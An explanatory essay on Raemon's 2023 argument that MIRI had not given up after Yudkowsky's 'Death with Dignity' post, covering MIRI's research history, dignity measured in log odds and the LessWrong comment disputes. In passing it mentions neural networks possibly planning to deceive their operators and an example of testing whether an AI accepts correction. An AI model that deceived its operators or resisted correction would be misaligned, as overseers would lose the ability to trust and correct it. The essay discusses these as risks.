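# Raemon's argument that MIRI did not "give up" after "Death with Dignity"

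## MIRI before 2022 and what "Death with Dignity" said

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that works on the risk of human extinction from AI systems smarter than people. In April 2022 its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky published an essay titled "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy", and many readers concluded that MIRI had stopped trying to prevent a catastrophe it had warned about for nearly twenty years. On 3 February 2023 a writer who goes by Raemon disagreed in a post titled "I don't think MIRI 'gave up'". Who is right depends on what Yudkowsky wrote in the essay and what MIRI did before and after it.

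Both posts appeared on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. MIRI created the site and owns its domain, according to LessWrong's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)* page, but a separate team runs it. Raemon, whose real name is Raymond Arnold, belongs to that team and was not writing as MIRI's spokesman. He has been a LessWrong organiser since 2011, by his own account on LessWrong's staff page. Nate Soares, a former Google engineer, was MIRI's executive director in 2020 and is now its president. He and Yudkowsky did the most to set MIRI's research strategy.

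### MIRI's plans from 2000 to 2020

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, originally to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. He assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He then decided this was wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment, the problem of building AI systems that reliably pursue what their makers intend. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities of people who cared about extinction risks and wanted to reason well. In 2013 its main focus became Agent Foundations, mathematical research on how idealised agents reason and decide, alongside an effort to get the young alignment field outside MIRI off to a good start. From 2017 to 2020 it focused on new, engineering-heavy research directions.

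In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) described the purpose of the mathematics as "deconfusion", by which he meant being able to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense by accident. Agent Foundations researchers studied, for example, how a system can reason about a world that is larger than itself and contains it. They hoped the answers would help whoever eventually built artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the broad abilities of a human mind, to see the problem clearly, but they did not expect the answers to be a recipe for safe AI.

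The 2017 research directions had the same purpose but a different method. MIRI's staff wrote software to test their intuitions, much of it in the programming language Haskell, and looked for new foundations for optimisation. Today's neural networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers in small steps to reduce errors, and the result is hard to read. MIRI wanted an alternative that would be transparent from the beginning. MIRI kept the technical details secret by default, so outsiders could not judge how well the work was going. Soares was optimistic in 2018, saying that "none of us expect this research to die soon".

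Two years later, the project had "largely failed", Soares wrote in a passage that Malo Bourgon, then MIRI's chief operating officer, quoted in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020). Soares meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. He could not tell whether the fault lay in the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. The trouble was partly that the work was going too slowly. With AGI possibly near, he reasoned, researchers in that position are "better off giving up and pivoting to new projects". So about fifteen months before the Death with Dignity essay, a MIRI leader had publicly used the words "giving up" about a line of research.

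MIRI was now "regrouping". Some of the staff on the 2017 directions left, some tried to rescue the work, and others moved on to new experiments. The leadership listed a few possible futures, such as housing several unrelated approaches or committing to a single new one after a period of exploration, but entered 2021 without choosing one. MIRI was also "quite pessimistic" about most proposals from the rest of the field, so it could not simply join other groups' work. Some mathematical work in the older style continued in public. MIRI had enough money. It spent a little over $7.4 million in 2020, expected to spend between $6 million and $7.5 million in 2021, and skipped its usual winter fundraiser because it had no firm plan to show donors.

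### "More dignity" in November 2021

In early September 2021 Yudkowsky held an online chat about AGI with a group of anonymous invitees, and MIRI (2021) published the transcript on 11 November. One participant asked how he would reallocate the field's researchers if he were dictator. He first said he didn't know. He saw no way out through hard work alone. He said people could hope for a "miracle" and try to prepare for it, which would probably look like "Trying to die with more dignity on the mainline" (the course of events he thought most likely).

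In its index to the conversations of that autumn, MIRI describes "miracle" as Yudkowsky's hyperbole for a "positive model violation", a surprise that shows his model of the world was wrong in a good way. The reasoning is roughly that if your best model predicts you will lose, you can win only if it is wrong in your favour. You don't know where it might be wrong, and no particular error is likely enough to bet on, but you can build things that would help in many of the lucky cases. Yudkowsky's main example was the ability to run large machine-learning projects in secret with trustworthy people. Suppose somebody found an unexpectedly good alignment technique that still needed a year of careful work on a powerful system. A group with such a team could use the discovery, whereas in a field that published everything, a careless competitor might finish first.

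Yudkowsky kept using the word "dignity" through the autumn. *Times that Eliezer has mentioned dying with dignity*, a compilation of quotations from those conversations, includes a ranking of three failures. Developers who want an AI to accept correction might train it in one setting and hold back a harder setting as a test. It is undignified to train on the test, less dignified to see the system fail the test and proceed anyway, and even less dignified never to have thought of a test. Dignity here loosely measures how competently people behave before they lose, and he defined a unit for it the following April.

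### The April 2022 post

LessWrong dates the post 2 April 2022, 12:43 AM, presumably in universal time, since Yudkowsky says in the text that it went up on 1 April. In the opening summary, he calls it obvious that humanity will not solve alignment, or even try very hard. "Since survival is unattainable", he continues, people should shift their efforts to helping humanity die with slightly more dignity.

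Yudkowsky argues for this pessimism in only a few paragraphs. He wrote that MIRI had not solved alignment "and at least knows that it didn't". He thought the schemes of Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, had no chance of working in time. He expected Chris Olah's research on what happens inside neural networks to produce, at most, a speculative warning that some system might be planning to deceive its operators. Managers would then carry on anyway, because they would have no known way to fix the problem and their competitors would be close behind. Even if the leading companies held back, he thought a less careful laboratory would destroy the world about a year later. These paragraphs are mostly assertions, and the supporting arguments are in the long conversations from the previous autumn.

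Yudkowsky then presents his proposal as a reframing, "especially on an emotional level". Because people find it hard to work for a goal they expect to miss, he offers them one they can reach. If Olah's work leads to a warning that managers ignore, humanity still dies, but with more dignity than if it had not tried to look and had no warning. He judges MIRI's record the same way, saying somebody had to make a serious attempt at the real problem in case that was all it took to solve it.

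He also admits to what he calls the real subtext: if his model turns out to be wrong in some helpful way, how well humanity can use that luck will depend on how much dignity it was already on course to die with. He writes that enough dignity might "in principle" mean not dying, but tells readers not to set their hearts on it, because surprises more often make hard projects harder.

### Dignity in log odds

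Yudkowsky ends the opening part of the post by defining dignity: "the measuring units of dignity are over humanity's log odds of survival". If the probability of survival is p, the odds are p/(1−p), and the log odds are the logarithm of that number. In base 2 the unit is the bit, and adding one bit doubles the odds. Odds of O correspond to a probability of O/(1+O).

If the chance of survival is 50%, the odds are 1:1, and one more bit doubles them to 2:1, which raises the chance to about 67%. If the chance is 0.1%, one more bit doubles the odds from 1:999 to 2:999, which raises the chance to about 0.2%. Both improvements are worth one bit of dignity, although the first adds about 170 times as many percentage points.

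| Chance of survival | Log odds in bits | Chance after one more bit | Gain in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | −9.96 | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | −6.63 | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 10% | −3.17 | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 0 | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 3.17 | 94.7% | 4.7 |

A graph of probability against bits is an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. Yudkowsky calls it the logistic success curve and places humanity far down the flat part on the left. This is the basis for the joke that a project which doubles the chance of survival "from 0% to 0%" contributes one bit. A rise from 0.004% to 0.008% is a doubling, but both figures round to zero. The joke would not work with a true zero, which stays zero when doubled. Yudkowsky's older essay *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities* points out that a probability of exactly zero corresponds to log odds of minus infinity, which no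 finite amount of evidence can shift, and argues against ever using one. So the "0%" in the post, like the word "unattainable", cannot be literal if the definition is to make sense.

Log odds rise and fall with probability, so an act adds dignity exactly when it makes survival more likely, and ranking actions by dignity gives the same order as ranking them by the chance of survival. (This requires averaging the probabilities before taking the logarithm. A gamble that moves a 0.1% chance to either 1% or 0.01%, with equal probability, raises the overall chance to about 0.5% and is worth about 2.3 bits. Averaging the log odds of the two outcomes would wrongly value it at about zero bits.) Bits also add up, and ten of them would lift a 0.1% chance to just over 50%. Yudkowsky grants this but says he doesn't expect it to happen. He expects a handful of projects to contribute a few bits, and then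 bad news to take more away.

He had used the same curve in his 2017 dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, in which a security expert named Coral advises an investor whose start-up has no grasp of security. Coral says tactful advice might improve the odds against success from 1,000,000:1 to 200,000:1, which is still a move from 0.0% to 0.0%, and concludes that the investor should triage and give up on what nobody can save. In 2022 he used the same arithmetic to argue for carrying on. The difference is presumably that an investor can back another company, while humanity has no other Earth.

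### The questions and answers

The rest of the post, which is most of it, is a dialogue with an imaginary reader. The reader first asks whether dying with dignity means accepting death and no longer fighting a hopeless battle. "Don't be ridiculous", Yudkowsky answers. "How would that increase the log odds of Earth's survival?" But he also says that he had fought hardest when the chance of survival seemed to be around 50%, had burned himself out to some degree, and was now taking some time partly off "and trying a little less hard". He reasons that people should exhaust themselves in the steep middle of the curve, where effort improves the chance of survival most. He therefore counts in bits when he explains why anyone should continue, but in something closer to percentage points when he decides how hard to work. He adds that fighting a little longer still earns a little more dignity.

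Next he considers a tempting alternative, which is to act as if some clever scheme will work because we are all dead otherwise. *MIRI's “Death with Dignity” in 60 seconds*, Cleo Nardo's summary from December 2022, explains the choice well. People who despair of a goal tend to do nothing, and if they cannot change their psychology, they can change either their beliefs or their goal. Changing their beliefs means adopting a false hope, which leads to more false beliefs as people draw conclusions from it. Changing the goal from survival to better odds of survival does less damage.

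Yudkowsky's own objection is that people never stop at one comforting assumption, because each new piece of bad news tempts them to make another. If every assumption has a 20% chance of being true and they are independent, four of them together have a 0.16% chance, and a person who has made all four is planning for a world that almost certainly doesn't exist. He also writes that in a field this untested and treacherous, a plan that looks 40% likely to work actually has no chance. He has no data for so steep a discount and argues by analogy with rocket prototypes and computer security. He thinks the worlds that survive contain people who kept an accurate picture of their situation and were ready when a surprise came, a point he had made about miracles the previous autumn.

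In several answers, Yudkowsky then rejects things a desperate person might do. He says that running through the streets wailing makes the belief look foolish, and that people who have lied to keep others calm or to attract resources cannot coordinate with others when an opportunity appears. He also rejects extreme and unethical acts, which he says would not save the world anyway.

The last question is whether the post is an April Fool's joke. "Why, of course!" Yudkowsky replies, and then calls it a preview of what he might need to say later if things really became that desperate. When the relieved questioner asks which version to believe, he tells them to work out what is true and consider nothing else. Just before this exchange, he explains that people who might panic should have an easy line of retreat, so he has already told readers that the denial is a way out before he offers it. The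 gloom was certainly not a joke, since he had said much the same thing, in the same words, seven months earlier in the September chat. The same cannot be said of the title, which describes a new strategy for MIRI, because the post contains no decision about the institute's staff, budget or research.

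## Why many readers took the post as surrender

Even a careful reader could take the essay as surrender. The title includes both MIRI's name and the word "strategy", and the summary calls survival unattainable. Its author, who co-founded MIRI and was the person most associated with it, wrote that he was now trying a little less hard.

The wording further down is just as bleak. Yudkowsky mostly writes about MIRI's work in the past tense, which makes the effort sound finished. He says nobody could have known the real problems would be too hard until MIRI made "the only attempt at solving them that would ever be made". When the imaginary reader asks whether such plain talk might cause panic, he answers that there are "no plans left to avoid disrupting". Anyone who had followed MIRI also knew that it had given up its main line of research in 2020 and had not announced a new one, and the essay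 seemed to explain why.

Yudkowsky's definition of dignity is evidence against reading the post as surrender, but it comes after about twenty paragraphs on how humanity will die, and he follows it with advice not to hope for much. Readers had to decide which part was the main message, and some decided that the post was a surrender even with the definition.

### AI_WAIFU's objection

The most prominent of these was a commenter called AI_WAIFU, who argued that, whatever the odds, making it your goal to help humanity die with dignity is, on an emotional level, "tantamount to giving up". AI_WAIFU wrote that people with that goal would not fight nearly as hard, and that if humanity did survive, they would realize they had been aiming at something other than survival. AI_WAIFU expected the essay to produce "ineffective doomerism" rather than dignified effort, and thought it was inconsistent with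 Yudkowsky's own fiction, whose hero refuses to accept death. The comment ends with a promise to make a plan and get to work.

AI_WAIFU's claim is about motivation, not about whether MIRI had closed its research or Yudkowsky had the odds wrong. Pointing out that the goals of dignity and survival lead to the same ranking of actions doesn't answer it, because two people can agree on the ranking and still work with very different energy.

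The commenter Vaniver replied with an analogy about someone who decides early in life to build a time machine because a working one would be immensely valuable. The evidence gets worse over the years, but the stakes seem too high to allow pessimism, so all the person's plans assume that time travel is possible. Someone who could admit the real odds might choose a saner project and invent flying cars. Vaniver read Yudkowsky as telling people where the battle line is, so that they would stop sending bombers too far behind it to hit anything.

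The analogy explains why plans should match the real odds, but it is an awkward defence against the charge of giving up, because the inventor who turns to flying cars has given up on the time machine. Yudkowsky wants his readers to keep working for survival and change only how they measure their progress, so they have no equivalent of the flying car.

Rob Bensinger, MIRI's communications lead at the time, liked both Yudkowsky's essay and AI_WAIFU's comment. He thought the essay guarded against people losing sight of reality, and the comment against people losing their motivation. He advised readers to try several attitudes and keep whichever worked for them. He also said he would not recommend the "Death with Dignity" framing to everyone doing good work on the long-term future, which suggests that it was not MIRI policy.

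Readers reacted in opposite ways. One wrote that the essay, together with a report on another alignment proposal, had convinced them that nobody knew what to do and that they should try to solve alignment themselves. Others said much the same. Another complained that the anime protagonist had just told everyone there was no hope, and went drinking. We can't tell which reaction was more common, because we only know about the readers who chose to comment.

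### Ladish and the ordinary meaning of the phrase

Within about a week, Jeffrey Ladish (posting as landfish) published a longer reply, *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022). He accepted, at least for the sake of argument, that humanity was very likely doomed and that people should maximise the log odds of survival. He thought his own strategy was identical to Yudkowsky's, but he objected to the name. When he searched for "dying with dignity", the first results were about terminally ill patients voluntarily ending their lives. In ordinary English the phrase means accepting inevitable death instead of fighting it, and defining it in terms of log odds does not remove that association.

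Ladish took his alternative from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A player who is far behind can try to limit the damage, but that usually just means losing more slowly. A good player works out which cards could still win the game (the "outs") and plays as if one of them will come. Such players know they will probably lose, but keep looking for a way to win until the game is over. Ladish pictured this kind of player as careful and engaged, and the dying patient as peaceful but no longer fighting.

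Yudkowsky presumably had someone more like a soldier in mind. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, the friendly summary from December 2022, describes soldiers in a hopeless battle who resolve to fight to the last breath rather than persuade themselves that a miracle will save them. It also admits that a lot of the community thought the essay was bad and that some thought it was harmful even to read.

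Commenters found a weakness in the card-game version. A *Magic* player knows what is in the deck, but nobody has a list of the ways humanity might survive AI. People who play to the outs they can think of may ruin others they haven't noticed, and a hundred people doing this separately could easily undermine one another. One commenter added that the slogan doesn't account for how much pain a plan would cause. A drastic action that improves the odds by 2 percentage points might be worth a lot of pain, while one that improves them by 0.02 points might not be, but someone following "play to your outs" would take either if it were the best available.

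Another commenter defended dignity as a better measure than the chance of survival. If every plan seems to leave that chance at 0%, you can't use it to choose between them, but you may still be able to tell which plan is more competent and honest. The commenter compared this to a programmer who doesn't know where the bugs are and tidies up the code anyway.

Ladish conceded that he knew of no outs himself, but he was more worried that people would stop looking for them. He said a leading alignment researcher had just told him that Yudkowsky's constant talk of plans failing had hurt their motivation, though this is only one anecdote. Ladish was very confident that the phrase was bad for him, but not that his replacement would suit people in general. Although he understood the definition and shared the aim, the phrase made him think of a patient who has stopped fighting. Readers who skimmed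 the essay or saw only its title had even less reason to read the phrase differently.

### How much of it was a joke?

The April Fool's question at the end of the post added to the confusion. One commenter argued that if Yudkowsky thought the situation was this desperate, then calling the essay only a preview of what he might need to say later was the kind of lie he had condemned a few paragraphs earlier. Someone replied that the line was like saying "I'm a teapot", which deceives nobody because everybody knows it is false. The first commenter then asked what everybody was supposed to know. This was a fair question, because people in the same thread were still asking whether Yudkowsky was serious.

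Raemon was himself confused ten months before he wrote in MIRI's defence. He said he saw no reason not to take Yudkowsky at his word that the chance of survival was 0%, and he could not tell whether the real figure was supposed to be 0.1, 0.001 or 0.00000001. Bensinger thought the zero was obviously a non-literal way of describing a chance so low that it is hard to say how low, and one that could improve a great deal without reaching 10%. He would have been shocked to hear Yudkowsky put it at one in a billion. He would have believed that Yudkowsky meant one in 100,000, though that was also much lower than Bensinger's own estimate.

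Another commenter was angrier and suspected that the joke gave Yudkowsky plausible deniability for extreme claims with little support. This commenter also noticed that an essay about a new strategy contained almost nothing about what MIRI would do differently, and wanted Soares and Bourgon to explain the official position independently of Yudkowsky.

Bensinger answered in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares had read and endorsed. He said that, as far as he knew, only the title and the answer to the April Fool's question were jokes. The title was funny because "death with dignity" is not a strategy. Neither is a way of staying motivated, nor a high p(doom), which is a belief that AI will probably cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. He said the rest was Yudkowsky's honest view and an honest suggestion to people who shared his pessimism. The essay was therefore not a preview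 of what Yudkowsky might say later, although Yudkowsky had written in it that it was.

Bensinger then listed five things the title might mean and marked each one true or false.

| Possible meaning | Verdict | Reason given |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A plurality of the research leadership, weighted by influence on decisions, thinks humanity's chance of success is very low, and MIRI will continue to decide accordingly | True | Not wildly different from much of MIRI's past |
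| Everyone on the research team thinks the chance is extremely low, say below 5% | False | A staff survey from the year before |
| MIRI will require its researchers to think in terms of "death with dignity" | False | MIRI does not dictate its researchers' probabilities or how they motivate themselves |
| MIRI has decided to give up on reducing existential risk from AI | False, "obviously" | None |
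| MIRI is making pessimism part of its identity and will refuse to become more optimistic if things improve | False, "obviously" | None |

The one meaning he accepted is narrower than it may look, because a plurality need not be a majority and the weighting gives Yudkowsky and Soares more influence on the result than a head count would. Bensinger added that individual researchers did not need approval from either of them to choose a direction. He also pointed out that low estimates were not new. In 2014, before Soares became executive director, the *Financial Times* reported that he saw only a 5% chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. His estimate rose above 10% after a conference in Puerto Rico, where important people in the field impressed him, then fell again as politics got worse and he lost confidence in those people.

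This history is probably the best argument in the comment. If Soares could lead MIRI for years after giving humanity a 5% chance, a low estimate does not show that a person has stopped trying. It doesn't settle whether Yudkowsky had given up, because he said his pessimism had reduced his effort at least somewhat.

Bensinger used the word "obviously" in addressing whether MIRI had given up, but offered no evidence. The endorsement makes his answer authoritative about what Yudkowsky and Soares intended. But readers could not learn from it what MIRI would do next, which was what the angry commenter had asked.

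### Five answers from MIRI's researchers

The second verdict drew on a survey that Bensinger ran in 2021 among people working on long-term risks from AI. For the relevant question, respondents estimated how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The five MIRI researchers who answered gave 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%, for an average of 80% and a median of 70%.

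Five answers are enough to refute a claim about *everyone*, because it takes only one exception, and three of these were exceptions. The researcher who answered 66% left up to a 34% chance of things going well, which is on the steep part of Yudkowsky's curve, where one more bit would raise the chance to about 51%. The researcher who answered 98% left at most a 2% chance.

The survey can't show much more than that. Bensinger warned that the five respondents might be more pessimistic or optimistic than their colleagues. He listed the answers without names, so they don't show whether the leadership was among the more pessimistic. The answers were also a year old, although he did not think views at MIRI had changed much since. Nor can they be read as estimates of the chance of survival, because the question includes futures in which people survive but lose most of what they might have had, and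 leaves out disasters in which an AI does exactly what a malicious owner wants.

### Why the explanation did not settle it

The angry commenter thanked Bensinger and said the reply helped a lot, but added that confusion "shouldn't be surprising" if this was MIRI's best account of what the essay meant. The essay joked about which of its parts were jokes, and its background was in a series of conversations so long that the blogger Scott Alexander had written a summary of just one of them. The commenter thought MIRI could have saved itself trouble by saying some of this months earlier, and that Yudkowsky's dismissal of nearly everyone else's research, with no advice on what to do instead, had left some people feeling "hung out to dry".

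Bensinger replied that MIRI had said similar things in public several times, and he objected to any rule that would make people more careful about publishing gloomy estimates than cheerful ones. He recommended clearer thinking, resolving the field's big disagreements, new approaches to alignment, and skilled teams that could make use of a lucky surprise. Someone who had given up would not have made these recommendations. But he agreed that MIRI was overdue for a post setting out its strategy, so there was no such post for readers to find.

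His explanation was also one comment in a thread that grew to more than 540, and the title spread without it. In December 2023 Wolf Tivy, an editor at the political magazine *Palladium*, used the title as evidence in his article for the magazine, *God Hates Singletons*. *God Hates Singletons* argues that no AI could keep its goals and its unity well enough to rule the world permanently, and cites MIRI's long search for mathematical designs that would provably have those properties. MIRI and others failed to find any, Tivy writes, "and they have given up", announcing a "death with dignity" strategy that was "only nominally tongue-in-cheek".

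Tivy is talking about a research programme here, but the programme Soares had called a failure in 2020 was the newer, engineering-heavy work, not the mathematics. Tivy cited the post's title as proof that MIRI had given up, but Bensinger, with Yudkowsky's approval, had called the title a joke twenty months earlier.

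## Raemon's argument and the dispute in the comments

Raemon's February 2023 reply takes about four minutes to read, and much of the detailed argument is in the 64 comments. Raemon and MIRI staff both took part in that discussion. The staff agreed with his conclusion but disputed a point he had conceded.

In those comments, Raemon said he wanted to dispel the idea that MIRI had given up, which he said "sure feels true" but makes no sense once you think about it. He granted that MIRI had "at least temporarily" given up on carrying out technical research agendas itself. But he said research was not the only kind of output, and most of MIRI's output now consisted of telling people why their plans wouldn't work. He admitted that this work was not much fun, but thought it was clearly good and important if you believed what MIRI believed.

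Someone who doesn't share MIRI's view may find its criticism useless or even harmful. That is a reason to think MIRI was wrong, but not that it had given up, because people who argue against plans they consider fatal are still trying to prevent a catastrophe.

### Was it obvious?

The post's title originally included the word "obviously", softened by "IMO" (in my opinion) and a question mark. Raemon came to regret the word, partly because it was a pet peeve of his when people used it as a "rhetorical bludgeon". He had also found that some smart, thoughtful people sincerely meant something else by "giving up", although he still suspected something fishy in their reasoning. It still felt obvious to him that MIRI hadn't given up.

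A MIRI staff member told him that it *was* obvious. To think MIRI had given up, this person wrote, you have to believe about four false things at once, and Yudkowsky's essay or the comments on it explicitly deny several of them. The list that followed was longer than four. You would have to:

- miss Yudkowsky's definition of dignity, which makes it a matter of reducing the chance of catastrophe;
- take the title seriously, or forget that MIRI employs people other than Yudkowsky;
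- assume that MIRI's people were writing all their recent LessWrong posts for fun;
- believe that Yudkowsky or MIRI would quit because of a high p(doom), or because of sadness or burnout;
- probably be wrong about how much technical research MIRI was doing, since it had done a lot less in, say, 2014;
- probably be wrong about whether MIRI was looking for valuable things to do and would take an opportunity if it saw one;
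- misunderstand MIRI's spirit, and how pessimistic it already was in 2017.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks MIRI had simply stopped. The point about 2014 is a particular problem for people who measure commitment by the amount of research, because by that standard MIRI was closer to giving up then than in 2023.

But some of these mistakes were much easier to make than others. Readers could find the definition of dignity by reading to the end of the essay's opening part, but people outside MIRI couldn't check how much research it was doing, because it kept most of the details secret. Yudkowsky had also connected burnout with effort himself when he wrote that he was trying a little less hard, though he didn't go as far as readers who concluded that he had partly given up.

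The staff member explained the point about opportunities with an analogy to GiveDirectly, a charity that sends money to poor people. If GiveDirectly realised that its method wasn't getting money to the poor cost-effectively, and paused most of its donations to work out what to do next, the staff member argued, that would be very different from giving up on poverty.

The analogy shows that pausing is not the same as giving up, but it is less convincing when the pause is long. MIRI had said it was regrouping in 2020, and more than two years later it still had no technical agenda that it treated as an overriding priority. If GiveDirectly stopped for that long and its founder wrote that an end to poverty was unattainable, its donors would reasonably ask whether it meant to start again. The answer would depend on whether its staff were still looking for a better method and would use one if they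 found it. According to the staff member, both were true of MIRI.

*Three Missing Cakes, or One Turbulent Critic?*, a later essay about a dispute over a LessWrong critic, makes almost the opposite complaint, that MIRI's defenders were too calm about the admission of failure. It criticises "MIRI apologists" for not noticing that "Death with Dignity" ought to have been a "halt, melt, catch fire" moment. The phrase is LessWrong slang for discovering a mistake so serious that you should stop and rebuild your thinking.

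### Four meanings of "give up"

The staff member's one hesitation was that the quotation marks around "giving up" in Raemon's title might mean somebody was using the phrase in a nonstandard way. It could mean, for instance, that MIRI had no concrete strategy it was particularly committed to as an organisation and was pessimistic about finding one. That claim would be either true or false for reasons that weren't obvious. If long titles were allowed, the staff member's favourite included the words "as I understand that phrase".

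The same ambiguity had already come up in a separate LessWrong discussion. A poster wrote that MIRI was giving up on its current approach to agent foundations, then had to explain that they were using "agent foundations" broadly, for any attempt to understand agency from the ground up. They meant that MIRI was moving away from the approach it had found most promising, not that it had dropped the mathematical programme of that name.

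| Meaning of "give up" | Who used it | Claim about MIRI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop trying to prevent a catastrophe | Raemon and MIRI's staff | MIRI had not done this |
| Lose hope of success | Readers who treated a high p(doom) as surrender, as a MIRI staff member described them | Yudkowsky and Soares thought success very unlikely |
| Drop a method or kind of work | Soares in 2020; Raemon, about technical agendas | Soares recommended it for researchers on a failing project; Raemon thought MIRI had done it, at least for a time |
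| Have no favoured plan | A MIRI staff member, guessing what others might mean | Either true, or false for reasons that are not obvious |

One of these can easily be true without the others. A doctor may have little hope for a patient and still try another drug, and a researcher may drop a method because another looks better. MIRI's staff kept returning to the first meaning, where their case was strongest. Most of their critics had noticed something that fits one of the other meanings.

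### Had MIRI given up on technical research?

Raemon conceded that MIRI had at least temporarily given up on carrying out technical research agendas, but MIRI's staff said this was false. The first to reply was a commenter named Duncan, almost certainly Duncan Sabien, who elsewhere writes about MIRI's predictions as things "we" have been saying for years. He provided operations support to one of MIRI's research teams.

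Duncan wrote that the Agent Foundations work had "stuttered" as the team went remote and its membership changed, but had never stopped, and that the team he supported had also worked continuously since 2017. He suggested Raemon meant that Yudkowsky and Soares would both have said in 2020 that they regularly spent working hours every day on a direct technical research agenda, but would both have said in 2023 that they did not.

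A MIRI colleague agreed with Duncan and restated the claim more precisely, saying that Yudkowsky and Soares did not at the time see a technical agenda promising enough that they wanted to focus on it personally or have MIRI make it an overriding priority. The colleague added that other MIRI researchers seemed more optimistic about some of the technical work.

The two sides largely agreed about the facts but disagreed about whom "MIRI" referred to. Raemon was roughly right if it means the research leadership, but wrong if it means all employees, because some of them were doing technical research. His wording is more misleading than Duncan's, since a reader could easily conclude that the research teams had stopped working.

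The corrected version still describes a large change. Yudkowsky and Soares were, in the colleague's words, "a major part" of the research leadership and played a huge role in setting strategy. They had led the 2017 research directions, but by 2023 they had stopped working on any agenda of that kind and did not want the organisation to prioritise one.

The colleague also insisted on the words "temporarily" and "currently", and thought the claim that MIRI had given up replaced "we don't know what to do" with "we know what to do, but we don't want to do it". The colleague could see an argument for calling MIRI adrift or saying it didn't know what to do, and was puzzled that people had passed over these "perfectly serviceable pejorative options" for an untrue one.

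One explanation for the puzzle is that people were already using the phrase "giving up." In 2020, Soares had used it about failing research projects, and commenters had argued over it in April 2022 before Raemon used it. "Adrift" would probably have been fairer, but Yudkowsky's essay did not suggest that word.

### Did years of thin output justify the inference?

One commenter attributed about half of the impression that MIRI had given up to its "general lack of visible activity over the last few years". Raemon thought this was quite false. He said MIRI had probably produced more visible output in the past year than in the previous several, counting published conversations and essays.

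The commenter conceded that those writings were valuable, but said the remark was about how things looked in April 2022, before most of them existed. The sparse period was roughly 2017 to 2021. The commenter was also thinking of direct alignment research, and remembered MIRI producing much more of it, and hosting more workshops, from 2013 to 2016. Because MIRI is small, the commenter tended to think about individuals, and so saw the 2021 conversations as "Eliezer yells at people" rather than as an organisation publishing detailed material on AI risk. The commenter concluded that people could reasonably have been moving towards "MIRI is giving up" long before the essay.

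A former MIRI employee was not so sure. This person agreed that MIRI had withdrawn to concentrate on research, collaborated less and kept its results private, and thought that about a year of intellectual output had been lost to a health experiment of Yudkowsky's. But the former employee had also been involved in several attempts to find more researchers for MIRI until around the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, which suggests that MIRI had not given up at that point.

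Someone from MIRI then gave a "very crude" outline of its priorities:

| Period | Priority |
| --- | --- |
| Before about 2013 | Communication |
| 2013–2016 | Communication and research |
| 2017–2020 | Research |
| From 2021 | Communication |

The MIRI commenter said that MIRI had changed its mind about the best use of its time but had not given up in any of these periods. The years 2013 to 2016 looked more productive because MIRI wrote up more of its research, not necessarily because it did more. The commenter thought the critic had combined two separate misunderstandings into one story. Someone who paid little attention in 2017–2020 might have mistaken the lack of publications for a lack of work. Someone who followed MIRI in 2021–2023 might have misread its new writing, or ignored it because it wasn't technical.

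MIRI has the stronger case for 2017 to 2020. It announced in 2018 that it would keep its results secret by default, so outsiders should have expected it to publish little whether its research was going well, going badly or barely happening. Its silence was therefore weak evidence that it was idle. Its budget was better evidence, and MIRI was spending more than $7 million a year by 2020.

The critic's case is stronger for 2021. By then MIRI had said that its main project had largely failed, and it had not announced a replacement, so secret work on that project could no longer explain its silence. In MIRI's crude outline, communication became the main focus that year, but the conversations didn't begin to appear until November. MIRI later said that its work in this period included discussions with other people in the field and write-ups of its background views, and it judged that the write-ups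 had helped people understand its perspective. Readers in, say, June 2021 could not have known that these were coming.

Another commenter applied an even stricter standard, saying that MIRI's last big output was Arbital, a website for explaining difficult ideas, and that lightly edited conversations were not a substantial research result. The commenter admired the formal work of Scott Garrabrant, an Agent Foundations researcher, but saw little use for it in alignment because it doesn't deal with the kind of systems machine learning produces. The commenter compared it to formal logic, which people in the last century expected to be highly relevant to AI but which, in the commenter's view, turned out to be completely irrelevant.

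Others disagreed about the usefulness of logic and of Garrabrant's work. One expected his recent work to help explain how competing motives inside a trained AI system win control of its behaviour, and thought it would matter much more if machine learning alone didn't lead to AGI. Another wrote that formal logic gives a model an "incredible boost" once its uncertainty is low enough for logic to apply. Whoever is right, the objection is to the usefulness of the research. It doesn't show that MIRI gave up, because a group that spends years on the wrong mathematics is still trying.

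Secrecy caused resentment as well as confusion. In another LessWrong discussion, a commenter said donors could fairly be angry that Yudkowsky had realised in 2015 that he had no workable plan and had not said so until "Death with Dignity". Someone else disputed this reading of the podcast interview behind the claim. In any case, the disclosure came before "Death with Dignity", since Soares's verdict on the 2017 research directions was public in 2020 and Yudkowsky's remark about seeing no way out through hard work was public in November 2021.

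The complaint about output came up again in the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*. A commenter suggested that even where MIRI couldn't describe a dangerous project, it could give the cost, the hours of work, the general type of project and whether it was still running. A MIRI employee replied that people might be overestimating the role of secrecy. The employee said MIRI had made its research private by default years earlier for fear of speeding up progress towards superintelligence, but that this wasn't why it didn't publish exhaustive lists of outputs and budgets. The reply makes MIRI sound less secretive, but it also weakens secrecy as an excuse for the missing lists.

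### Research as practice

One commenter accepted Raemon's concession and asked whether it was a good idea for MIRI to stop. If somebody one day has an insight that unblocks alignment, he argued, somebody else will have to turn it quickly into mathematics, then into designs for AI systems that accept correction, and then into code. A society loses technical skills over a generation as people die, and an institution can lose them much faster as its staff leave. So he thought MIRI should perhaps keep up some technical research simply to "stay in practice".

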